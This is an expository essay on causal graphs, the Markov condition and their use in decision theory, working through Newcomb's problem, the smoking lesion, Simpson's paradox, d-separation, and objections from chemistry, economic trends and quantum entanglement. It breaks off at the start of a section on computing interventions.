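# Causal graphs and the Markov condition in decision theory

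## The decision problems and the ideas needed to model them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. Most versions rank the options by expected utility, an average of how good an option's possible results are, weighted by the probability of each result under that option. Since the early 1990s, some philosophers and computer scientists have taken those probabilities from causal graphs. A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop, where each arrow stands for a direct causal influence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the operator do(X = x) to represent setting the variable X to the value x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer influence it.

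The method rests on an assumption called the Markov condition. A variable's parents are the variables with an arrow into it, and its descendants are the variables reached by following arrows out of it. The condition holds when each variable, given its parents, is probabilistically independent of every variable that is not its descendant. This links the arrows to the correlations one should expect. Much of the difficulty in applying causal graphs to choice comes from this assumption.

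### Probability and expected utility

The conditional probability of a state S given an act A, written P(S | A), is P(S and A) divided by P(A), if P(A) is not zero. S and A are independent when P(S | A) = P(S), so learning one does not change the probability of the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. To use invented numbers, suppose that 60 of 100 students study and 54 of those pass, while 20 of the other 40 pass. Then P(pass | study) is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9, and P(pass | not study) is 0.5. The overall chance of passing is 0.74, so passing and studying are not independent.

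A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability if the agent performs the act. If passing is worth 10 to the student, failing is worth 0, and studying lowers the utility of either outcome by 2, then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7 and not studying has 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she should study.

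The encyclopedia's student first reasons that he should not study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. This is an argument from dominance. One act dominates another if it gives a better result in every state of the world. The argument fails here because studying raises the probability of passing. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the act makes no difference to the state, and the dispute in what follows is largely over what "makes no difference" should mean.

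### Why correlation is a poor forecast

An agent comparing options has to ask what would happen under each. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of an act x as the sum, over all outcomes y, of P_x(y) × U(y), where U(y) is the utility of y and P_x(y) is the probability that y would occur had the agent done x. He complains that decision theorists have written a great deal about U and rather little about P_x.

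The conditional probability P(y | x), which the student used, is not in general the right choice for P_x(y), as Pearl's examples show. A low barometer reading goes with storms, so anyone who relied on the conditional probability would push the needle up to keep the storm away. People who go to the doctor are more often seriously ill than people who do not, so a patient who relied on it would stay at home to improve the odds of being healthy. Both correlations are real and useful for prediction, but they no longer hold when someone acts on them, because the reading does not cause the weather and the appointment does not cause the disease.

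More data would not solve the problem either. Pearl's *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will* works through an example in which 20 of 40 patients who took a drug recovered, compared with 16 of 40 who did not take it. Within each sex, however, the drug looks harmful. Among men, 18 of 30 takers recovered, compared with 7 of 10 non-takers. Among women, 2 of 10 takers recovered, compared with 9 of 30 non-takers. The drug looks better overall because men recovered more often than women whether or not they took it, and more men took it. A doctor who went by correlations would prescribe the drug to a patient of unknown sex, then withdraw the prescription on learning the patient's sex, whichever it was.

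The same numbers could also arise if the two groups were patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment, and the drug worked partly by changing blood pressure. Splitting the patients would then hide part of the drug's effect, so the overall recovery rates, 50% against 40%, would be the right ones to use. The same table therefore supports prescribing the drug under one causal story and withholding it under the other. Pearl concludes that the decision must depend on causal considerations, since the statistics are identical. I see no way to avoid this conclusion for ordinary medical choices, but the disputed cases are more unusual.

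### Newcomb's problem

Two boxes stand in front of you. A clear one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box, or both. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. You know all this.

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
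|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box in each column, so it dominates. Yet the opaque box turns out to be empty for nearly everyone who takes both and full for nearly everyone who takes it alone.

In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner gave his *Scientific American* column over to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who had reviewed the readers' letters on the puzzle. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both; most of the rest thought the set-up impossible or proposed to cheat. The letters suggest that both answers appeal to people outside philosophy, though they don't show which is right.

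### The smoking lesion

In one decision problem, a gene makes its carriers love smoking and also gives them lung cancer. Smoking itself is harmless and you would enjoy it, but you cannot find out whether you carry the gene. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which uses an arterial lesion instead of a gene, assigns 1,000 units of utility to smoking and 1,000,000 to not dying of cancer. Carriers develop the cancer 99% of the time and other people 1% of the time.

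A smoker therefore gets 1,001,000 without cancer and 1,000 with it, while an abstainer gets 1,000,000 without cancer and nothing with it. Newcomb's problem has the same payoffs. In both problems, one act is better in either state but is also a sign that you are in the worse state.

Because readers find it hard to forget that real cigarettes cause cancer, *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) instead uses chewing gum and a gene that predisposes people to throat abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. Gum protects both groups a little, but gum-chewers die far more often overall because most of them carry the gene.

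### The twin prisoner's dilemma

You and an opponent are in separate rooms, and each of you chooses to cooperate or defect. You know that your opponent runs the same program as you on the same input. The table gives your payoffs, and your opponent's are symmetric.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting scores more points in each column. But two copies of one program give the same output if both run without error, so the game will end in 3 points each or 1 point each, and neither copy can score 5 or 0.

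Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the Prisoners' Dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. In both puzzles, an agent can take or leave a small sure gain, and a large gain depends on something the agent cannot influence, which is a prediction in Newcomb's problem and the other prisoner's choice in the Prisoners' Dilemma. Lewis pointed out that the best way to predict someone is to build a replica and watch what it does. The replica could be a flesh-and-blood duplicate or "a pattern of bits in a computer". The prediction need not come before the choice, so long as the choice has no effect on it.

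Lewis set the payoffs so that defecting always gains exactly $1,000. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 points if the other prisoner cooperates and 1 point if the other defects, so it still dominates. Lewis also showed that, if utility is proportional to money, the conflict arises as soon as the agent rates the predictor's average reliability above 50.05%. An ordinary fellow prisoner with similar habits might well exceed that threshold.

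### Two rules for choosing

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose effects have the highest expected utility, which in a causal graph means the expected utility under do(act).

Both rules recommend that the student study, provided that studying causes the higher pass rate. They give different answers to all three problems above. An agent who follows standard EDT takes only the opaque box, abstains from smoking and cooperates with the twin, while one who follows CDT takes both boxes, smokes and defects. Some evidential theorists reject some of the standard EDT answers. Yudkowsky and Soares mention refinements by Ellery Eells and by Richard Jeffrey under which an evidential agent smokes and also takes both boxes.

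The case for one-boxing is that one-boxers get rich. Causal theorists usually answer that the predictor has set up a prize for irrationality. Lewis argued for two-boxing on the grounds that whoever takes the thousand ends up with a thousand more than he would have had by declining it. Stern, in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* (2026), leans towards the causal side but is dissatisfied with the answer about prizes for irrationality. It seems a truism that one should choose whatever one expects to leave one better off, and he thinks causal theorists should either find a way to keep the truism or give a better reason for rejecting it.

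Both camps try to use the easy cases to settle the hard one. In Nozick's easy case, a man's father may have carried a gene that causes a fatal disease and also inclines people to scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer graduate school to professional baseball, but chooses baseball to make it less likely that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and concluded that dominance should be set aside only when the act influences the state, not when it merely changes our estimate of the state. That favours taking both boxes. But he cautioned that a clear case cannot settle an unclear one until somebody explains why the second is less clear.

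Yudkowsky argued that Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem differ in a way that their payoff tables do not show. Before the predictor makes its forecast, a CDT agent will accept a binding commitment to take only one box, because the commitment causes the million to be there. The same agent will refuse a commitment never to smoke, because that commitment has no effect on the gene. I think this much is right, but it leaves open whether the difference still matters once the box is full or empty. Yudkowsky and Soares believe it does. In their functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision function that would be best if every instance of that function produced it. Such an agent takes one box, smokes and cooperates with its twin.

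### From Nozick to causal graphs

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, invented Newcomb's problem, and Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. The best-known decision theory at the time was Jeffrey's, which weights outcomes by their probability conditional on the act. Nozick showed that this rule and the dominance principle, both standard, lead to opposite choices in Newcomb's problem.

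Robert Stalnaker proposed a repair in a letter of May 1972, later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980). He replaced the conditional probability P(S | A) with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, S would obtain". He wrote that an act can be evidence for a happy state without contributing to it, and that "only an ostrich" would count that as a reason to act. He also described a smoker who thinks it equally likely that cigarettes cause cancer and that a shared genetic background explains the correlation between smoking and cancer. This case is more realistic than the smoking lesion because the smoker does not know which causal explanation is true.

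Gibbard and Harper (1978) developed and published the proposal in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits them with separating a measure of how welcome the news of an act would be from a measure of how well the act would serve the agent's goals.

Their formula requires each conditional to be true or false, which is awkward for chancy acts. If nobody tosses the coin, it may be neither true that the coin would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails. Brian Skyrms in 1980 and Lewis in 1981 therefore avoided using the conditionals. In Lewis's version, the agent lists the hypotheses K about how the things she cares about depend on her acts, and computes the expected utility of A as the sum of P(K) × U(K and A). The weights P(K) do not vary with the act. In Newcomb's problem, the two relevant hypotheses are that the opaque box is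 full and that it is empty, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 under each. Lewis wrote that the non-causal theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

These theories specified how an agent should act on her causal beliefs, but gave her much less help in representing those beliefs or checking them against data. Work in statistics and artificial intelligence supplied the missing methods. *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines 1993) set out axioms connecting causal graphs with probabilities and a theorem on the effects of manipulating a variable. In the same year, Pearl's *A Calculus of Pragmatic Obligation* used a causal graph to analyse actions and their expected utilities. His *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995) then showed how to tell from a graph whether non-experimental data are enough to identify a causal effect.

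Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour brought the two lines of work together in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), where they argued that much of the quarrel between evidential and causal theorists is misplaced. On their account, the two camps differ in whether they condition on an event or on an action that brings the event about. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, spells out the consequence that a single rule, maximising conditional expected utility, yields the causal advice for an agent who regards herself as intervening and the evidential advice for one who does not. Meek and Glymour took no stand on how an agent ought to regard herself.

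Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* (2017), raises three problems for the proposal and suggests that fixing them leads back to more or less what Lewis and Skyrms already had, in which case the graphs would add little. The proposal also needs a principle that lets an agent infer from "I am intervening" that "my act is uncorrelated with everything it does not cause", including the predictor's forecast. Meek and Glymour derive that principle from the axioms for causal graphs, mainly the Markov condition.

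## What the Markov condition says and when it holds

Meek and Glymour's principle about intervening agents relies on the Markov condition. The condition is a theorem about models of a certain kind, but philosophers have disputed whether real situations fit such models, using examples from chemistry, economic history and quantum physics.

### From arrows to probabilities

Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, and Yudkowsky both explain the machinery with a sidewalk. The season affects how likely it is to rain and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and a wet sidewalk is more likely to be slippery. The graph has five arrows:

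- season → rain
- season → sprinkler
- rain → wet
- sprinkler → wet
- wet → slippery

The arrows show what depends on what, but not how strongly. For that, each variable needs a table of its probabilities given its parents. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product with one factor per variable:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

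This product is the factorisation of the joint distribution. Yudkowsky's illustrative figures are 25% for summer, 80% for no rain in summer, 30% for the sprinkler being on in summer, 99% for a wet sidewalk when the sprinkler is on without rain, and 80% for a slippery sidewalk when it is wet. Multiplying them gives a probability of about 4.8% that all five conditions hold together.

Any distribution over five variables equals a product of this form if each factor conditions on all the variables before it. That follows from the definition of conditional probability, whatever the variables describe. The graph adds assumptions by leaving some of those earlier variables out of the factors. Writing P(wet | rain, sprinkler) in place of P(wet | season, rain, sprinkler) assumes that the season gives no further information about wetness once you know about the rain and the sprinkler, which data could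 refute. The omissions also reduce how many numbers are needed to specify the distribution. If every variable has two values, an unrestricted distribution needs 31, while this graph needs 11.

The Markov condition extends these omissions to every variable in a graph. Rain is independent of the sprinkler given the season, and slipperiness is independent of the season, the rain and the sprinkler given wetness. Philosophers say that a variable's parents "screen off" the variable from its non-descendants, meaning that it is independent of those non-descendants once the parents' values are known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), this form of the condition is equivalent to the product formula for any graph without loops.

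### Why independent errors give the condition

Probability tables do not explain why the parents should screen anything off. Structural equations do. A structural equation computes a variable from its parents and an error term, which stands for everything outside the model that helps to fix the variable's value. For the sidewalk, Pearl writes:

- season = U₁
- rain = f₂(season, U₂)
- sprinkler = f₃(season, U₃)
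- wet = f₄(sprinkler, rain, U₄)
- slippery = f₅(wet, U₅)

The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. The right-hand side produces the left-hand side, and one can replace an equation without changing the others. The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the error terms. If U₂ is a random number between 0 and 1, and it rains in summer whenever U₂ is below 0.2, then the chance of rain in summer is 20%, although nothing in f₂ is random. An error term can also stand for specific causes, such as morning dew and a firefighting helicopter, which are Pearl's examples of what U₄ might contain.

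If these equations contain no loops and their error terms are independent of one another, the resulting probabilities satisfy the Markov condition for the graph. This is theorem 1.4.1 in Pearl's book *Causality*, and Huber restates it in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*.

The proof starts by listing the variables so that each comes after its parents, which is possible because there are no loops. For any variable X, one can arrange the list so that all of X's non-descendants come before it. Each variable before X is a function of its own error term and the error terms of variables listed before it, so none of them depends on X's error term. Once the values of X's parents are fixed, the only remaining uncertainty about X comes from its own error term. Learning the value of any other earlier variable gives information about earlier error terms, but these are independent of X's, so it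 gives no further information about X, as the Markov condition requires. Applying the same step to each variable in turn yields the product formula.

The error terms must be jointly independent, not just independent in pairs. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they match, any two of the three variables are independent, but any two together determine the third. If the error terms of three unconnected variables were related this way, a graph with no arrows would violate the Markov condition even though no two of its variables were correlated.

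### Reading independences off a graph

The parental form of the condition deals with one variable and its parents, but an agent often has questions about variables further apart in the graph. For example, if she already knows the season, should learning that the sidewalk is slippery change her estimate of whether the sprinkler is on? Pearl's test for such questions is d-separation, which checks whether information can pass along each path between two variables. A path can follow arrows in either direction, but whether information can pass along it depends on how the arrows meet at each variable in the middle.

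| Pattern | Example | Middle variable unknown | Middle variable known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | rain → wet → slippery | Open | Blocked |
| Fork | rain ← season → sprinkler | Open | Blocked |
| Collider | rain → wet ← sprinkler | Blocked | Open |

A single blocked point blocks the whole path. If the known variables block every path between two variables, they d-separate the two, and the Markov condition implies that the two are independent given the known variables. *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* calls this the global form of the condition and cites several proofs that it is equivalent to the parental form. The d-separation test also finds every independence that follows from the shape of the graph alone.

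Chains and forks behave as most people expect. In a chain, rain is evidence about whether the sidewalk is slippery until you know whether it is wet. In a fork, rain is evidence about whether the sprinkler is on until you know the season. Colliders are less intuitive, because learning about a common effect makes independent causes dependent. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* gives the example of a sprinkler that switches on at random, whatever the weather. Normally, you learn nothing about rain from seeing that the sprinkler is off. But if you already know that the grass is wet, you learn that rain is the likely explanation.

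Suppose that on a summer day rain has a probability of 20%, the sprinkler independently has a 30% chance of being on, and the sidewalk is wet exactly when it rains, the sprinkler is on, or both. The probability of a wet sidewalk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. If you see that it is wet, the probability of rain rises from 20% to 0.2 / 0.44, or about 45%. If you then learn that the sprinkler is on, that explains the wetness, and the probability of rain falls back to 20%. If you instead learn that the sprinkler is off, it must have rained.

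Conditioning on a descendant of the collider has the same effect, but weaker. Suppose 80% of wet sidewalks and 10% of dry ones are slippery. Seeing a slippery sidewalk raises the probability of rain to about 39%. Then learning that the sprinkler is on lowers it to 20%, while learning that it is off raises it to 67%. This is why the definition treats a collider as open when either the collider or one of its descendants is known. So if an agent conditions on the season to make rain and the sprinkler independent, also conditioning on how slippery the sidewalk is would make them dependent again.

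### Different arrows with the same correlations

D-separation lets an agent read a list of independences off a graph. Inferring the graph from the list is harder, since several graphs can share the same list. Pearl's smallest example has two variables, fire and smoke. Suppose that fire has a probability of 1%, and that smoke has a probability of 90% with fire and 5% without it. The probability of smoke is then 5.85%, and the probability of fire given smoke is about 15.4%. With the right probability tables, a graph with an arrow from fire to smoke and a graph with an arrow from smoke to fire produce the same joint distribution, but only the first correctly implies that clearing the smoke does not put out the fire.

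With three variables, the chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z all imply that X and Z are dependent until one learns Y and independent afterwards. Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and no amount of data on correlations can distinguish them without further assumptions. The collider X → Y ← Z instead makes X and Z independent until one learns Y and dependent afterwards, a pattern that no other graph on those three variables implies. Yudkowsky points out that observation alone can therefore sometimes reveal the direction of causation. If, on summer days, rain and sprinkler use are unrelated overall but related when the sidewalk is wet, this favours the theory that both cause wetness over the theory that wetness causes both.

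The two causal stories behind the drug trial have no such signature. One has arrows from sex to drug and from sex to recovery, and the other has a chain from drug through blood pressure to recovery. Both graphs also have an arrow from drug to recovery, so every pair of variables in each graph is connected. Yudkowsky notes that graphs like these require no independences and can't be tested without an experiment.

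For this reason, a Bayesian network is not necessarily a causal graph. A Bayesian network is any loop-free graph whose product formula reproduces the distribution, so the graph with an arrow from smoke to fire qualifies. In a causal graph, the arrows must also point from causes to effects. Pearl decides the direction by asking which variable responds to which, a question about mechanisms whose answer usually comes from outside the data. Knowing the time order helps a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a theorem of Pearl's under which the distribution determines a unique graph if only earlier variables can cause later ones and three other conditions hold. Every combination of values must have positive probability, no common causes can be missing, and the graph must satisfy the Markov condition but fail it if any arrow is removed. Assumptions about the form of the equations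 can also help. If the equations are linear and the independent errors are not normally distributed, two variables are enough to tell cause from effect.

Most methods for learning graphs from data also assume faithfulness, the converse of the Markov condition. The Markov condition requires the independences implied by the graph to hold in the probabilities, and faithfulness requires that no others hold. Faithfulness can fail when two effects cancel. Let Y = X + U_Y and Z = 2X − 2Y + U_Z, with X and the two error terms independent. X influences Z both directly and through Y, but substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = −2U_Y + U_Z, so X and Z are independent.

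*Graphical Causal Models* likens such cancellation to an elaborate conspiracy among the probabilities, which almost any change in one of them would destroy. For linear equations, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that the coefficients producing exact cancellation form a set of measure zero, so coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never cancel exactly. This is a good reason to discount accidental cancellation, but a weaker reason to discount cancellation produced by a regulator. A good thermostat makes the indoor temperature nearly independent of the outdoor temperature because it turns up the heating in response to the cold. Agents who compensate for disturbances have the same effect, so anyone inferring a graph from agents' behaviour should rely on faithfulness more cautiously. The Markov condition does not require faithfulness, because an arrow permits a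 correlation without guaranteeing one, and the condition restricts only pairs of variables that lack a suitable connection.

### The sealed envelopes

A dice example shows what goes wrong when a graph leaves out a common cause. Yudkowsky imagines rolling a die, writing the result on paper and sending sealed copies to two confederates, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Each rolls another die, opens the envelope and announces the sum of the two numbers. The confederates' rolls are so far apart in space and so close in time that no signal could pass between them.

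Someone might model each place separately. In Mongolia the local die influences the local sum, and on Neptune likewise. That gives two arrows with no connection between the two halves:

- Mongolian die → Mongolian sum
- Neptunian die → Neptunian sum

Each half is correct by itself. A sum of 10 has probability 3/36 = 1/12, and so does a sum of 4. But with no path between the halves, the Markov condition makes the two sums independent, so the graph assigns probability 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144 to a 10 in Mongolia together with a 4 on Neptune. That combination can't happen, because a sum of 10 requires at least a 4 in the envelope, and then the sum on Neptune is at least 5.

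In the structural equations, the Mongolian sum depends on the Mongolian die and an error term, and the Neptunian sum depends on the Neptunian die and another error term. Each equation is accurate, but the two error terms are equal because both are the number in the envelope. The assumption that they are independent is therefore false, and the theorem does not apply.

Adding the envelope as a variable with an arrow to each sum repairs the graph. Given the number in the envelope, each sum depends only on the local die, and the two dice are independent. The probability of a pair of sums is therefore the product of their probabilities given the envelope number, averaged over the possible numbers. A 10 requires an envelope number of 4, 5 or 6 and a 4 requires 1, 2 or 3, so the probability of a 10 in one place and a 4 in the other is now zero. The probability of two 10s is 3 × (1/6)³ = 1/72, twice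 what the faulty graph gives.

The added variable must also be detailed enough. Suppose the graph recorded only whether the number in the envelope was high (4 to 6) or low (1 to 3). Given a high number, a sum of 5 on Neptune has a probability of 1/18. But if the Mongolian sum is 12, the envelope must contain a 6, and a 5 on Neptune is impossible. The coarser variable summarizes a real common cause but does not screen the sums off from each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists variables that are too coarse and variables that overlap in meaning among the standard reasons the condition can fail.

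When a modeller knows that two error terms are correlated but can't measure the source, the usual notation is a dashed arc or a double-headed arrow between the two variables. A graph is Markovian if all its errors are independent, and semi-Markovian if its only correlated errors are the ones marked by such arcs. In the envelope case, the arc would join the two sums. Yudkowsky objects that the ordinary product formula then fails, so one can no longer turn the graph into a probability distribution. He prefers to put the envelope back in the graph.

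According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, d-separation still holds in a semi-Markovian graph if the full graph, including the hidden cause, satisfies the Markov condition. The arc is treated as a path with arrowheads at both ends. The Mongolian die is independent of the Neptunian sum because the path between them has a collider at the Mongolian sum. Once you learn that the Mongolian sum is 7, the two become dependent, since a roll of 1 on the Mongolian die then means that the envelope contains a 6.

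No influence travels from Mongolia to Neptune in this example. Yudkowsky compares it to sending one of a matched pair of socks to a distant star. When you see that the sock at home is black, you know at once that the other is black too, although nothing has happened to the distant sock.

### Theorem or empirical claim

As the envelopes show, adding variables can often rescue the Markov condition, which might make it look unfalsifiable. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts two ways the condition's leading defenders understand it. Pearl treats it as the theorem about independent errors, together with a belief that large-scale systems are deterministic. On his view, a graph that violates the condition leaves out something relevant, and the modeller should keep adding variables until the remaining error terms are independent. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines instead make the empirical claim that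 well-chosen large-scale variables will satisfy the condition relative to their true causal graph.

They argue for this on the grounds that many systems appear to satisfy the condition and that ordinary experimental practice depends on it. When researchers decide by coin toss who receives a drug, they remove every other cause of receiving it. If treatment and recovery are still correlated, the researchers conclude that the drug affects recovery. This inference assumes that a treatment with no other causes is independent of whatever it does not affect, which is a special case of the Markov condition. Meek and Glymour's inference about an intervening agent has the same form, with the agent's act in place of the randomised treatment. Anyone who rejects the condition entirely therefore has to explain why randomised trials work. The best-known objections apply only to unusual systems, so they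 do not require such an explanation.

### The chemical factory

In Nancy Cartwright's counterexample, a factory uses a process that produces a chemical with probability 0.8 on any day it runs. A pollutant appears whenever the chemical does, and only then. Cartwright stipulates that the process is their only common cause and that neither causes the other.

The Markov condition implies that, on days when the process runs, the chemical and the pollutant appear together with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the chemical appears alone with probability 0.16. In the example, they appear together on 80% of those days and the chemical never appears alone, so the process, their common cause, does not screen them off from each other. A researcher who trusted the condition might mistakenly explain the remaining correlation by drawing an arrow from the chemical to the pollutant, then advise the factory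 to destroy the chemical to get rid of the pollution.

An obvious reply is to add a variable for whether the reaction actually takes place. The reaction occurs on 80% of the days when the process runs, and it then produces both substances. The two substances are independent given this variable, so the condition holds. Cartwright's stipulation rules this variable out, so the dispute is over whether the stipulation could be true. It is hard to believe of a real chemical plant, because whether the reagents meet at the right temperature is a physical fact that comes before both products, and a chemist could in principle measure it. The example is therefore more convincing as a description of what a counterexample would look like than as an actual counterexample.

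Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defend the condition more ambitiously, arguing that it follows from the nature of causation. They connect it to the idea that causes are means of changing their effects. Roughly, changing the error term of a variable X changes X, and affects other variables only through X. If X does not cause Y, changing X's error term leaves Y unchanged, so X and Y should be uncorrelated once X's parents are fixed. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), they concede that Cartwright's criticisms exposed gaps in their original argument. They reconstruct the argument and also question her view of whether the condition holds when causes act by chance.

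Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, replies that the proof is invalid. She also holds that its premise is only that a relation which passes a certain kind of test is causal, and does not concern the use of causes to manipulate effects. In the factory example, if a single chance event produces both substances, there is no way to manipulate each one separately. An argument that starts from separate manipulation therefore assumes the independence it was supposed to establish. This objection seems sound. It leaves the condition without a proof from the concept of causation, but gives no reason to expect the condition to fail in everyday systems.

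Processes that may be fundamentally random are better candidates for violating the Markov condition. *Interactive Causes* treats indeterministic decay as the major counterexample to screening off by common causes. If a particle at rest breaks into two, conservation of momentum sends the fragments in opposite directions. The particle's prior state may not determine the direction each fragment takes, in which case it does not screen off one fragment's path from the other's. The paper calls such causes interactive and revises the condition to allow for them. It also argues that some models with interactive causes cannot be faithfully reconstructed without them, so adding a hidden variable would not always be a harmless redescription.

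### Sea levels and bread prices

Other critics dispute that a correlation always needs a causal explanation. Yudkowsky defends the claim with the example of two coins, tossed far apart, that give the same sequence of heads and tails for a thousand tosses. Nobody would accept that correlation as unexplained. People would look for an influence of one coin on the other, or for something that influences both.

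In the philosopher Elliott Sober's counterexample, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both been rising for a long time, so years with high water tend to be years with expensive bread. But each rise has its own local causes, and it would be odd to look for a link between them.

In a toy version, the sea level in year t is t plus the result of a coin toss that counts as 0 or 1, and the bread price is t plus the result of another, independent toss. Over ten years the two series are strongly correlated, because a high sea level indicates a late year and late years have high prices. Within any one year they are independent. Year-to-year changes in the two series are also uncorrelated. This is why statisticians who work with data over time routinely compare changes or remove the trends.

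Defenders of the Markov condition can therefore say that the year screens off the two series. Sober's supporters can answer that the year doesn't cause anything, so it can't be a common cause in a causal graph. A better defence treats the value of each series at each date as a separate variable. The sea level in 1900 and the bread price in 1900 are then two variables, each with its own predecessors, and the condition implies that they are independent given those predecessors. This independence concerns what would happen across many possible histories, whereas the observed correlation comes from many dates in a single history.

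The defence succeeds, but it makes the condition harder to test, because nobody can rerun the nineteenth century. This matters little to a decision maker, who normally knows what year it is. Given the year, she learns nothing more about the water in Venice from the price of bread in London, so even an evidential decision theorist would have no reason to buy cheap bread in the hope of keeping Venice dry.

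### Entangled particles

Quantum physics includes correlations that neither a missing envelope nor a trend can explain. A source sends two entangled particles in opposite directions, and a device at each end measures one particle's spin as "up" or "down". When both devices measure in the same direction, the results are always opposite. The measurements can be so far apart that neither result could influence the other unless the influence travelled faster than light.

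A common cause could explain the results so far, since the particles might leave the source carrying opposite instructions. This explanation runs into difficulty when each device has three settings, 120 degrees apart. The results are always opposite when the devices use the same setting, but quantum mechanics predicts opposite results only one time in four when the settings differ.

Suppose that a common cause, unrelated to the choice of settings, screened off the two results. The results would then be independent given the cause, and since they never agree when the settings are the same, the cause must fix the result for every setting in advance. So one particle has three fixed results, each up or down, and the other has the three opposite results. At least two of the first particle's results must match, because there are only two possibilities. Measuring one particle at each of those two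 settings gives opposite results. So however the results are fixed, they are opposite for at least one of the three pairs of different settings. If experimenters choose among the pairs at random with equal probability, they should find opposite results at least a third of the time. Quantum mechanics predicts a quarter of the time, and experiments of this general kind have agreed with quantum mechanics.

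Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines avoid this problem by limiting their claim to large-scale variables. One can also keep the condition by adding an arrow for a faster-than-light influence, or by letting the settings correlate with the particles' instructions. Hausman and Woodward's argument has little force here, because it requires a way to change one result separately, and nobody can choose how a spin measurement comes out. If the measurement is a truly random event that settles both results together, the case has the structure Cartwright wanted, and there is no earlier detail left to add.

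These correlations matter for decisions because people can bet on them. In 2010 the physicist Eric Cavalcanti drew an analogy between the assumptions of causal decision theory and those of a theory in which particles carry local instructions. He argued that in some feasible games, a causal decision theorist who gives any credence to certain causal accounts of the experiment should bet against quantum mechanics, however much evidence supports it. Arif Ahmed and Adam Caulton developed similar bets in 2014.

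In one such bet, using the three settings above, an agent picks one of the three pairs of different settings and may pay 30 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the results are opposite. She believes that the particles already carry fixed answers and that her choice has no influence on them. Following causal decision theory, she assigns probabilities to the possible sets of answers without regard to which pair she is about to choose. Every set makes at least one pair a winner, so her probabilities of winning with the three pairs add up to at least 1, and the best pair has a probability of at least 1/3. She values that ticket at 33 cents or more and buys it. But tickets win a quarter of the time, so she loses 5 cents on average. An evidential decision theorist uses the observed frequency of one quarter for each pair and declines the bet.

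The agent can lose money even if she doesn't fully believe in fixed answers. If she gives the hypothesis a credence of 10% and otherwise accepts a probability of 1/4, her best pair has a probability of at least 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 1/4, or about 25.8%. She will then be willing to buy a ticket at 25.5 cents, and she will again lose on average.

The causal theorist has some replies. Ahmed and Caulton found the conflict under three of the eight hypotheses they considered about the experiment, and conceded that it does not arise on the many-worlds interpretation, in which every result occurs in some branch of reality. If the agent thinks that her setting influences the distant result, causal decision theory also uses the figure of one quarter and recommends that she keep her money.

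The hypothesis in the example is also peculiar, because fixed answers can produce the quantum frequencies only if they are correlated with the agent's choice of settings even though she does not influence them, much as the contents of the opaque box are in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist can say that nobody should take this seriously, because in a world where particles are attuned to experimenters' choices, coin tosses might equally be attuned to patients' health, and randomised trials would prove nothing. That is a good reason to give the hypothesis a very low credence. But the calculation above works for any credence above zero, though the agent's average loss per ticket shrinks as the credence does.

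## How an intervention is computed

A graph that satisfies the Markov condition describes what to expect of a system when nobody interferes with it. An agent can use the same graph, changing only how one variable gets its value, to compute what to expect if she sets that variable herself.

### Seeing and setting

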